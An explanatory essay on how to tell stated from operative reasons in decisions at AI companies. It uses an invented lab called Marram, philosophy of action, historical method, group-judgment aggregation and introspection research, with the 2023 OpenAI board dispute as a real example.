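# Explaining decisions inside AI organizations when safety is one motive among several

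## What does it mean to say that a safety concern caused a decision?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence often cite safety when they hold back a model, dismiss a leader or split in two, pointing to the dangers of the technology or to a mission of making it benefit everyone. Insiders and critics often attribute the same decisions to a personal quarrel, money or a struggle for control. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days. Evidence can help settle such disputes only once it is clear what the rival explanations mean. "A safety concern caused the decision" has several meanings, some of which are compatible with "the quarrel caused it".

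An invented case helps separate the meanings. Marram, an AI lab, plans to release a new model on 1 June. Since early April, its internal tests have shown that the model gives usable help to people who want to break into computer networks. Marram also has too few servers for the customers it expects. Its chief executive has been feuding for a year with the head of product, who has staked his reputation on the launch. On 17 May, a supplier tells Marram that a shipment of servers will be late. The next day, the chief executive postpones the release by six weeks, and the company announces that the model needs more safety work.

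A *stated reason* is the reason a person or organization gives for a decision. Marram's is safety work. An *operative reason* is one that moved the decision-maker, whether or not anyone stated it. The worrying tests may be both. If they did not move the chief executive, and the announcement hides her wish to humiliate her rival, they are a *pretext*, a stated reason that hides the operative one. A pretext can be true. The tests could be as bad as the company said, and a careful adviser could have recommended the delay, even if she acted from spite. If the tests and the servers both moved her, the announcement was incomplete, but the tests were not a pretext.

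The supplier's letter is the *trigger*, the event that explains why the decision came when it did. Marram's rules let the chief executive postpone a launch without asking the board. This is an *enabling condition*, a circumstance that made the decision possible without giving anyone a reason for it. The shortage of servers, by contrast, did give her a reason. *Misattribution* means crediting a decision to a motive that did not cause it, or overlooking one that did. A trusting reader who credits only the tests may make this mistake, as may a cynic who credits only the feud.

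### Having a reason and acting on it

A motive can exist and favour a decision without producing it. The trusting reader and the cynic both overlook this when they infer that a motive produced a decision because it favoured it. The philosopher Donald Davidson explained the mistake in a 1963 paper, the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason for an action consists of an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Marram's chief executive wants to avoid arming criminals and believes that a delay will help, so she has a reason to delay. But a person can have such a reason, and do what it recommends, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". In one of Davidson's examples, a driver raises his arm as he nears a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, but he could be waving to a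 friend. He raised his arm for that reason only if he did it because of that reason, and Davidson argued that this "because" is causal.

Some philosophers reject that last step. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational*, grants that opponents such as Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have met Davidson's challenge to explain the "because" without causes. He instead defends the causal view by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no effect on their actions. The disagreement matters less for someone studying a lab, because both camps need to distinguish a reason a person had from the reason she acted on.

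The quality of a reason does not show whether anyone acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government acts partly because several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. People can also act on bad reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful, and the belief explains the killing although it is false. Likewise, if faulty test software had made Marram's model look dangerous when it was harmless, the safety concern could still have caused the delay. Discovering later that the model was harmless would not show that the company had lied.

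A chief executive may sincerely say that she delayed a model for safety and be mistaken, because she may not know which motive caused her decision. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and who is wrong about which motive made her do it. He thought such mistakes were especially likely when one motive pleases the agent and the other does not. He also came to believe that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers best.

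Who gained from a decision doesn't reliably show why it was made. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, if the delay at Marram ruins the head of product's year, that consequence doesn't by itself show that anyone intended it.

### Causes the decision needed and causes it did not

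Even if the tests did influence the chief executive, she might have made the same decision without them. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which she would not have made the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is appealing because it identifies what made a difference.

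The but-for test gives an odd answer, though, in cases of *overdetermination*, where two or more motives would each have been enough alone. If the chief executive would have delayed for the tests alone, and also for the servers alone, then neither is a but-for cause, and it seems that nothing caused the delay. Courts reject this reasoning for harms, and hold both wrongdoers liable when each did enough to produce the same harm. The looser notion of a *contributing cause* covers such cases because it includes any factor that helped to produce the decision, whether or not the decision required it.

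A motive can also be strong enough to produce an act and yet contribute nothing to it. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which Suzy and Billy both bear a grudge against a neighbour. Billy tells Suzy that he will throw a rock at the neighbour's window, so she stays at home, and he breaks it. Suzy would have broken the window if Billy had borne no grudge, but her own grudge played no part in breaking it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Four invented versions of the Marram case show how the status of the tests varies.

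| What was true of the chief executive | Were the tests a but-for cause? | Were they a contributing cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests, the servers and the feud all weighed with her, and without any one of them she would have shipped | Yes | Yes |
| The tests alone would have been enough, and so would the servers alone; both weighed with her | No | Yes |
| All three weighed with her; any two would have been enough, but no single one | No | Yes |
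| She decided out of spite before she read the test results, which would have been enough | No | No |

In the last row, the company's announcement is a pretext even though the stated reason would have led to the same decision. A defender of Marram might show that the tests would have stopped the launch anyway. That would be useful to know about the company, but it would not explain why it delayed.

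The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. In *Causation Outside the Law*, Peter Lipton (1992) discusses a case from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had never sped, he would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. Hardly anyone would call the earlier speeding a cause of the accident, and Lipton argues that this is because it made an accident no more likely. If Marram's chief executive was at her desk on the day the supplier wrote only because her flight was cancelled, and she would otherwise have let the launch go ahead, people would be about as reluctant to call the cancellation a cause of her decision.

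### Delay rather than what?

Two people can agree on all of this and still give different causes for the same decision, because they are comparing it with different alternatives. In another essay, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why there is famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why there is famine in India rather than in other countries. Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another has to cite a cause that made the difference between them. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why a philosopher went there rather than to Oxford, provided Oxford did not also invite him.

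Marram's decision to delay can be compared with at least three alternatives. If we ask why Marram delayed rather than shipped, the tests, the servers and the feud are all possible causes, and the counterfactual questions in the table apply.

If the question is why the decision came *now rather than last month*, the supplier's letter can explain the timing but the tests cannot, because they looked just as worrying in April. Davidson's theory allows for this, since beliefs and attitudes can last for years and some event has to set off the action, even if nobody can say afterwards which event it was. Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, drew a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. The date of the letter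 therefore does not prove that servers were the "real" reason for the delay. The weeks of inaction are still some evidence that the tests were not enough on their own, since the chief executive would otherwise have had no obvious cause to wait, unless she was hoping for a fix.

The third alternative is a milder remedy. Marram could have released the model to a small group of vetted customers, which would have limited both misuse and the load on its servers. If the chief executive refused even to discuss this, neither the tests nor the servers explain her refusal very well. The feud might explain it, since only a full postponement would take the launch away from the head of product. Real cases can raise the same problem. According to Fortune (2024), WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's removal, found that OpenAI's board had "broad discretion" to dismiss him but that his conduct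 "did not mandate removal". The board's discretion to dismiss him does not explain why the directors chose dismissal over a reprimand or closer supervision.

What counts as background also depends on the alternative being considered. Oxygen is background to a house fire, but Hart and Honoré noted that it can explain a fire in a laboratory built to exclude oxygen. Similarly, a chief executive's power to postpone a launch unilaterally is unremarkable in most companies, but it might be the first thing an investigator should mention if the lab's charter was supposed to reserve that power for the board.

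The choice of cause is still not arbitrary, because the answer depends on the facts once the alternative is fixed, and some alternatives are more useful than others. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would not help its owner much, since many of them also make the car run normally, and removing one might stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. People who want to reform how AI labs make decisions are in much the same position.

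### Two senses of "safety concern"

The word "safety" is still ambiguous. In the *narrow sense*, a safety concern is a belief that a particular product, or the pace of development, is dangerous. In the *broad sense*, it is a belief that a person or process cannot be trusted to oversee dangerous technology. Marram's worry about its test results is narrow. In a different version of the story, the model turns out to be harmless, but the chief executive learns that the head of product kept the first test results from her. She dismisses him because she fears what he will hide when a model really is dangerous. A safety concern caused this dismissal only in the broad sense, since she wasn't worried about any product and didn't want to slow development.

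People who use "safety concern" in different senses can thus appear to contradict each other when they do not. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, published in March 2024, attributed the decision to remove Altman to a loss of trust and denied that it arose from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This rules out a safety concern only in the narrow sense. Two months later, Fortune (2024) reported remarks by Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the removal, who said that she and her three colleagues had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. Her account is consistent with the summary, but it does not establish a safety concern in the broad sense either, since the directors of a furniture company might say the same about their chief executive. Distrust becomes a safety concern when people act on it because of the technology the distrusted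 person controls. Without some test for this, the broad sense would cover every quarrel in the industry. One such test is to ask whether the same conduct would have led to the same decision at the furniture company.

The check is harder to apply at AI labs than the furniture example suggests. Several labs began with a written mission to make powerful AI safe or beneficial, and some gave a nonprofit board or a trust the job of holding the company to it, so a director may regard almost any failure of candour as a threat to the mission. Employees often own shares whose value depends on the decisions they are asked to judge, and the labs compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power. Someone at such a company who wants to stop a launch or remove a colleague can therefore usually find a safety reason easily, and anyone who wants to discredit the decision can usually find a commercial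 one.

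## How do historians explain a decision that several people made for different reasons?

Historians have long had to distinguish the reasons people give for a decision from the reasons that drove it. In 431 BC, Athens and Sparta went to war, ending a truce meant to last thirty years. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, recorded the grounds "openly alleged on either side". Corinth, an ally of Sparta, complained, for example, that Athens had helped Corcyra against it at sea and had attacked Potidaea, a town that Corinthians had founded. But Thucydides thought the "truest reason", which people seldom mentioned, was that Sparta feared how powerful Athens had become.

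Whether the Spartans seem to have hidden this fear depends partly on the translation. In Richard Crawley's (1914), the real cause was the one "formally most kept out of sight", which makes the grievances sound like a pretext. In C. F. Smith's (1919), it was only "the least often advanced", and people can leave a motive unmentioned because everyone knows about it. Thucydides thought the grievances mattered too, and he narrated them at length so that nobody would have to ask how the war began. Athens had been growing for decades, so the grievances help explain why the war began when it did, much as the supplier's letter explained Marram's timing.

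Thucydides writes that the Spartan assembly voted for war less because of their allies' speeches than because they feared the growth of Athens, but it is hard to say which Spartans had that fear. Archidamus, one of the kings, wanted to wait because Sparta was not ready, while Sthenelaidas, the official who presided, called for war immediately. Thucydides could not have asked each voter, and some may have cared mainly about Corinth. Since a claim about an assembly's motive depends on claims about the people in it, it helps to start with one person.

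### Reconstructing one person's reasoning

The British philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood thought that historians explain actions by working out what the actor was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) describes his distinction between the outside and the inside of an event. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was a group of armed men crossing a river, and the inside was Caesar's defiance of Roman law. A historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar means, in Collingwood's words, "What did Brutus think, which made him decide to stab Caesar?"

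Collingwood said that historians explain decisions by re-enacting the actor's thought. He meant this in the ordinary sense that a reader who follows an argument of Plato's step by step thinks the same argument Plato did, without sharing his feelings. Some critics wrongly accused him of crediting historians with telepathy. The actor's thoughts don't have to be true to explain what he did. A man's fear of devils can explain why he won't cross the mountains, and someone who finds fears about AI absurd still has to accept that they can explain a frightened director's decision.

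William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), turned this into a more definite method. The historian reconstructs the agent's "calculation" of how to reach a goal in the circumstances as the agent saw them. Dray took an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In the summer of 1688, Louis XIV of France withdrew military pressure from Holland, although its ruler, William of Orange, was about to invade England. Louis expected an invasion to start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. Trevelyan called the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life, but if Louis had been right about the civil war, it would have been what Dray calls "the thing to have done".

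According to Dray, the historian starts by asking what would have made sense to an ordinary person in the agent's position. If the action doesn't fit, the historian looks for unusual beliefs, aims or principles that would make it fit, and needs positive evidence for each of them. To understand Disraeli, for example, a historian reads his dispatches, letters and speeches. The historian stops when the reconstructed reasoning matches the action, but resumes if new evidence shows, for instance, that the agent did not know a crucial fact. The agent need not have gone through this reasoning in words at the time.

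Dray also argued that an agent's reported reasons are not enough. The historian has to see how those reasons would have made the action right from the agent's point of view. Suppose Marram's chief executive said she had postponed the launch for safety work, but she assigned nobody to do any. Her stated reason would not explain a six-week delay unless she also believed something else, such as that an outside team was about to publish a fix.

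### Hempel's objection

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought that Dray's method left out the most important step. On Hempel's *covering-law model*, a historian or a physicist explains an event by showing that it follows from earlier conditions and general laws. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on Dray, notes that such an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. Dray's method does not seem to show this.

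*Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) compares the two forms of explanation. In Dray's form, the agent was in a certain kind of situation, and in that kind of situation the thing to do is *x*, so the agent did *x*. Hempel pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show only that *x* would have been reasonable, and people often fail to do what is reasonable. He therefore added the premise that the agent was rational at the time and replaced the principle about what to do with a generalization about what rational agents will probably do. That generalization describes how people behave, so it is the kind of law Dray thought historians could do without.

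Mixed motives make the objection more serious. At Marram, the tests, the servers and the feud could each justify postponement, so Dray's test cannot show which one explains it. Hempel also noticed that investigators infer what a person wants partly from what they think she believes, and what she believes partly from what she seems to want. The delay alone cannot show which combination produced it. "Rational" is also imprecise. Someone who judges each option by its worst possible result might delay, while someone who judges by the best might ship, and Hempel doubted that any single standard could settle which was more rational.

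Hempel's own remedy does not solve the problem of mixed motives. If rational executives in her position nearly always delayed, we could predict her decision but still not know whether she delayed because of the tests, the servers or the feud. A law that predicts the act identifies the motive only if it also distinguishes between the motives that were present.

The best reply to Hempel is to accept that a person can have a good reason and not act on it, and to look for evidence that connects this reason with this person's action. That evidence can include regularities, and Dray allowed for ones that are true of only one person. "Disraeli attacked Peel because he was ambitious" implies something about how Disraeli tended to behave, but nothing about politicians in general. If Marram's chief executive had held back two earlier models after bad test results, when servers were plentiful and her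 rival had nothing at stake, that would be a good reason to attribute her decision this time to the tests, without needing a law about executives. Davidson, who agreed with Hempel that reasons are causes, also argued that people can know that one thing caused another without knowing a law that links them. Dray thought that a pattern alone does not reveal the point of an action, so historians still need to reconstruct the person's calculation. They also need the pattern, or other evidence about the individual, to show that the person actually reasoned that way.

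Sometimes people decide without any calculation that a historian could reconstruct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that Collingwood makes the past too rational, and Dray admitted that some actions are hard to explain by his method. He cites a historian of the English Civil War who explained several of Cromwell's decisions by his habit of waiting in agonies of indecision and then acting on impulse. Dray thought it reasonable to start by assuming that people act for sufficient reasons, but he let evidence in a particular case overturn that assumption.

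### Three ways to explain a government

Historians often apply this kind of explanation to whole countries. They write, for instance, that Germany attacked Russia in 1941 because it feared encirclement. Dray thought such a calculation really explains the actions of the individuals who had authority to act for Germany. He also accepted "typical" calculations for groups, such as the Puritans who objected to taxes, if the group was homogeneous enough. He did not work out what to do when the individuals in authority disagreed.

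Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made that problem central to *Essence of Decision* (1971). In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. Allison explained these decisions three times, using a different model each time.

An analyst who uses the *rational actor* model treats a government as one person and looks for the goal that makes its action a sensible choice. The analyst relies mainly on the strategic situation, the available options and official statements of aims. On this account, the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less likely to start a war than an air strike, and because it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. This is close to Dray's method, applied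 to a country instead of to Louis XIV.

The *organizational* model starts from the routines of the large organizations through which governments act. Analysts who use it study manuals, standing plans, equipment and past practice, which can explain details that make little sense as choices. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but the crews built the launch sites without camouflage, in a layout that American analysts recognized from sites in the Soviet Union. Allison argued that the crews built the sites as they always had. Routine also affected the American choice. The Air Force told Kennedy that it could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy all the missiles, partly because its manuals classed them as mobile. This made a strike less attractive.

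In the *governmental politics* model, a decision results from bargaining among officials who have different jobs, interests and degrees of influence. Researchers use minutes, diaries, memoirs and interviews to learn who was in the room, whom the president trusted and what deadlines they faced. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an air strike. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, at first doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The president had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, and congressional elections were a few weeks away. Allison thought that such bargaining can produce a result that nobody wanted at the start.

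Some of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The Air Force's manuals help explain why Kennedy chose a blockade rather than an air strike, but not why he acted at all. At Marram, a release checklist might automatically halt any launch whose test scores pass a certain limit. An investigator who looked only for the chief executive's motive would then miss the relevant motives, which might belong to whoever wrote the checklist two years earlier.

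Critics have challenged Allison's models. Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) objected that a president appoints many of the officials and decides whom to listen to, so emphasizing bargaining can excuse the president. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) argued that Allison had stated the models too loosely to test them well, and that the governmental politics model contained too many variables. David Welch's *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992) disputed a slogan associated with that model, that where officials stand depends on where they sit. Welch found that officials' posts were a poor guide to their positions during the crisis.

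Some of Allison's evidence also turned out to be wrong. His first edition repeated a story that Kennedy had ordered American missiles removed from Turkey before the crisis and that officials had not carried out the order. Barton Bernstein, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980), argued from the records that Kennedy had asked about removing them but had not ordered it. People close to Kennedy had told the story, and it made him look better. Anyone who reconstructs a decision from participants' memories runs this risk, and the governmental politics model relies on such memories more than the other models do.

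### A majority without a shared reason

Even perfect evidence about every participant might not reveal a reason that belongs to the group. Suppose Marram's board of six directors is voting on whether to dismiss the chief executive, who is not a director. Dismissal needs four votes. She faces three charges, and all the directors agree that any one of them, if true, would justify dismissal. The names and votes below are invented.

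| Director | Did she hide test results? | Did she mislead the board about money? | Did she bully staff? | Should the board dismiss her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brandt | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chen | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duarte | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eklund | No | No | No | No |
| Farah | No | No | No | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

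The board is inconsistent even though every director is consistent. It rejects each charge by at least four votes to two and then dismisses her, although all its members agree that dismissal requires at least one charge to be true. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit studied groups of two or more people who judge several connected propositions, such as two charges and the claim that both are true. They proved that no voting rule can always give such a group a complete and consistent set of judgments while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for any consistent opinions the members hold, treat all members alike, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' opinions about that proposition.

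A board can avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of these conditions. If Marram's directors vote only on the charges and let those votes determine the decision, they will keep a chief executive whom four of the six want to dismiss. If they vote only on dismissal, they will remove her but be unable to announce any charge that a majority believes.

Their result concerns the judgments that a group endorses and doesn't directly show what caused anyone's vote. Adeyemi might sincerely believe that the chief executive hid the test results and still vote against her because of an old grudge. But the table does rule out the common inference that a charge had nothing to do with the dismissal if most directors rejected it.

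### When one vote decides

Suppose each of the four directors voted yes because of the reason in the table, would have voted no without it, and would not have changed their vote in response to anyone else's. Asking what would have happened without one of these reasons applies the counterfactual method that the sociologist Max Weber recommended to historians.

If exactly four directors vote in favour, each of their votes is *pivotal*, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. Without the belief that the chief executive bullied staff, for example, Duarte would vote no, and the motion would fail with three votes. Any motive that was decisive for at least one of these four directors is therefore a but-for cause of the dismissal, including the concern about bullying, which mattered to only one of the six directors.

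This makes it easy to exaggerate the importance of one motive. If Duarte had voted out of personal dislike, a critic could truthfully say that the chief executive lost her job because of personal dislike. It would be equally true that she would have stayed if Adeyemi had not worried about the tests. With a four-vote majority, proving that one motive was a but-for cause does not show that the others were not.

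The answer changes if Eklund comes to share Chen's view about money and casts a fifth vote for dismissal. The motion would then pass without Duarte's vote, or any other single vote. But a motive can still be a but-for cause, because directors can share one. Without the concern about the test results, Adeyemi and Brandt would both vote no, leaving three votes, which is too few. The concern about money was also necessary, because it moved both Chen and Eklund. The concern about bullying was not necessary, because it moved only Duarte.

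If *y* directors vote in favour and a motive was decisive for *m* of them, removing the motive leaves *y* − *m* votes. The dismissal fails if that number is below four, so the motive has to be decisive for at least one director when the vote is four to two, two when it is five to one, and three when it is unanimous. A motive that was decisive for too few directors to change the outcome may still be a contributing cause. Duarte's vote was one of the five that carried the motion, and it would have been needed if only three of the others had voted in favour.

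Each assumption can fail in a real boardroom. If Brandt also had a grudge that was reason enough to vote for dismissal, the test results were decisive only for Adeyemi. With five votes in favour, the motion would have passed without Adeyemi's, so the results were no longer a but-for cause. Directors also influence one another. Chen might vote for dismissal only after seeing that three colleagues will, in which case removing Adeyemi's motive would remove Chen's vote as well. Farah might vote no out of loyalty, knowing that the motion will pass anyway, but vote yes if it were about to fail. Then even a four-to-two vote would not make every vote pivotal. Directors who lose the argument also sometimes join the majority to show a united front, so a decision that depended on four people may be recorded as six to nothing.

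### When a board has a motive

A historian can safely speak of a board's motive when enough directors to carry the decision voted for the same reason. If four directors had voted to dismiss the chief executive because she hid test results, "the board dismissed her because she hid test results" would be shorthand for their shared reason. This is one way to make Dray's requirement that a group be homogeneous enough more precise.

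A board can also acquire a reason through its own procedures. Suppose that Marram's directors agree beforehand that hiding test results requires dismissal, and then find, by four votes to two, that she hid them. A director who voted against the finding might still vote to dismiss her because he accepts the board's ruling. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way can itself be an agent, with attitudes that do not simply mirror those of its members. It then makes sense to say that the board acted on the finding, although not everyone who voted for dismissal believed it. If instead a lawyer drafts the finding a week after the dismissal and all the directors sign it, the board has acquired a stated reason, but whether it acted on that reason still depends on what moved the directors when they voted.

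Directors who disagree about the reasons can often agree on a vaguer description. Adeyemi, Brandt, Chen and Duarte could all honestly sign a statement that they had lost confidence in the chief executive, and a reader would not learn that they had three different complaints. OpenAI attributed Altman's removal, by four of its six directors, to a "loss of trust", which could cover one shared complaint or several. A general description like this can still give the reason the directors acted if each would have forgiven any single incident but not the pattern. It would not do so in the Marram case, because each director acted on one charge alone. An accurate explanation of that case has to say that two directors voted to dismiss the chief executive over the test results, one over money and one over the treatment of staff, and that the motion needed all four votes.

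## How far can stated reasons be trusted?

The votes at Marram were easy to analyse because the table listed each director's reason. In a real case, an investigator has to infer those reasons, mostly from what the participants said. Historians call judging such statements *source criticism*. They ask who made a statement, to whom and when, what the speaker stood to gain, how the speaker knew, and what the speaker would have risked by lying.

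The reasons people give can depend on their audience, even when nobody is lying. Suppose that on 18 May, Marram's chief executive writes to her finance director that the company could not have served its customers in June anyway. An hour later, she writes to her head of security that the test results frightened her. Both messages could be honest, because people tend to tell each colleague about the part of a decision that concerns that colleague. An investigator who found only one message would probably attribute the decision to the wrong motive, or to only half of the right ones.

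How far a stated reason can be trusted also depends on whether the speaker knows it first-hand. A director can report what she believed when she voted, but when she explains a colleague's vote, she is passing on what he told her or guessing. If three newspapers quote three people who all heard the story from the same director, the investigator has only one witness.

| Source | Why it is useful | Typical bias |
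|---|---|---|
| Private messages before the decision | The writers do not yet know how events will turn out | They suit the message to the recipient, omit what both already know, and may be recruiting allies |
| Minutes | They record who attended, what options came up and how people voted | The note-taker compresses the arguments, and everyone may expect a court to read the result |
| Press statements drafted with lawyers | They fix what the organization was willing to claim on a given date | Vague wording that limits liability and that all the decision-makers can accept |
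| Sworn testimony | Opposing lawyers can press for details, and perjury is a crime | Rehearsed, narrow answers, often years later, and convenient lapses of memory |
| Commissioned reviews | Reviewers may see documents and question people on every side | The client usually sets the questions and decides what to publish |
| Memoirs | Authors can describe thoughts that no document records | Hindsight, self-justification and the wish to tell a good story |
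| Anonymous interviews | People can reveal things that might cost them their jobs | Readers cannot judge the speaker's stake, and the speaker risks little by lying |

The table does not rank these sources. An oath, for example, discourages false statements more than misleading ones. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, and didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. The OpenAI dispute has produced most of the kinds of source in the table. They include a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, who was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, and the WilmerHale review, of which OpenAI published only a summary.

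### How well people know their own reasons

Source criticism is better at catching liars than at catching people who are sincerely wrong about themselves, like Davidson's poisoner. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that such mistakes are common. In one experiment, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

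People also cited causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons answer from general theories about what influences people, without inspecting their own thinking. An experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* supports this. Some students read a version that described a baby's filthy crib, and others read one without the description. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. If a director explains her vote from such a theory, her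 explanation is no more reliable than a well-informed outsider's guess.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will explain choices they did not make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many readily justified the "choice", and some cited features that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In a follow-up article, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they complained that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but had no research programme continuing their work. Choice blindness shows that people can explain a choice fluently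 and sincerely without having a matching reason for it. It is weaker evidence about decisions that people argue over for weeks and then have to live with.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admitted that something else might have mattered more to the shoppers than position, and that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' thinking and not a part of it, so failing to notice it does not show that people are bad at observing their own thinking. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because she wants to know the causes.

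In newer experiments, people reported their reasons considerably more accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid more if they were accurate, estimated the weights less accurately than that person did. This suggests that people were doing more than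 inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

The participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features into a choice, and only 35% to 47% got this completely right. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate. A director's confidence about why she voted as she did is therefore poor evidence that she is right.

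These results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues showed people the relevant features and told them to pay attention to how they chose, while Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that few people would think of. If Marram's chief executive deliberately weighed the tests against the shortage of servers, she can probably say roughly how much each mattered. Her account of the feud's influence is much less reliable, because she may never have thought of the feud as a factor and has strong reasons to deny that it was one.

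How soon the chief executive gives her account also matters. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes a polarized debate in which Nisbett and Wilson's main opponents were the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Ericsson and Simon defended what people say while thinking through a task, but were more wary of explanations given afterwards. A note in which she compares her options on 17 May would therefore be better evidence than a careful interview a year later.

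### How well people judge each other's motives

People tend to overestimate how selfish others are, at least compared with what those others say about themselves, so outsiders who assume they can see the self-interest behind a flattering explanation may be wrong. In a 1998 study by the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, reported in the newsletter Experimental History, 63% of students said they would give blood for nothing and 73% said they would do it for $15. They guessed that only 32% of their peers would do it for nothing and 62% for the money. They expected payment to make a difference of 30 percentage points, but the difference in their own answers was 10 points and not statistically significant.

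This finding has held up well. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Miller and Ratner's studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons. Both groups overestimated the effect of payment on willingness to give blood, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations. They also overestimated how much people's views on smoking policy depended on whether they smoked, by about 0.8.

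In 1999, Chip Heath, who studies organizations, found something similar about work. In a survey he cited, 64% of people preparing to apply to law school said they were drawn to law because it was intellectually appealing or had always interested them. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers wanted the money. Heath then asked 74 business students to predict how classmates and bank employees would rank motives such as pay, job security and learning new skills. The students overestimated the importance of pay and security, even though he offered them $10 for accurate predictions.

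These studies all compare guesses about other people with what those people say about themselves, and people may flatter themselves. According to Experimental History, about 3% of people donate blood, so the 63% looks too high. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) describes experiments by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning that compared predictions with behaviour. People overestimated how much moral concerns would influence their own behaviour but predicted other people's fairly accurately.

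Cynics sometimes misjudge behaviour too. Ylikoski reports that in experiments where one person can entrust money to another, 80% to 90% of recipients typically honour the trust, but people expect only 45% to 60% to do so. Epley and Dunning suggested that people judge self-interest more accurately when the consequences are immediate and overestimate it when they are remote. If so, a cynic is more likely to be right about an employee who can sell shares next week than about one whose shares might be worth something in ten years.

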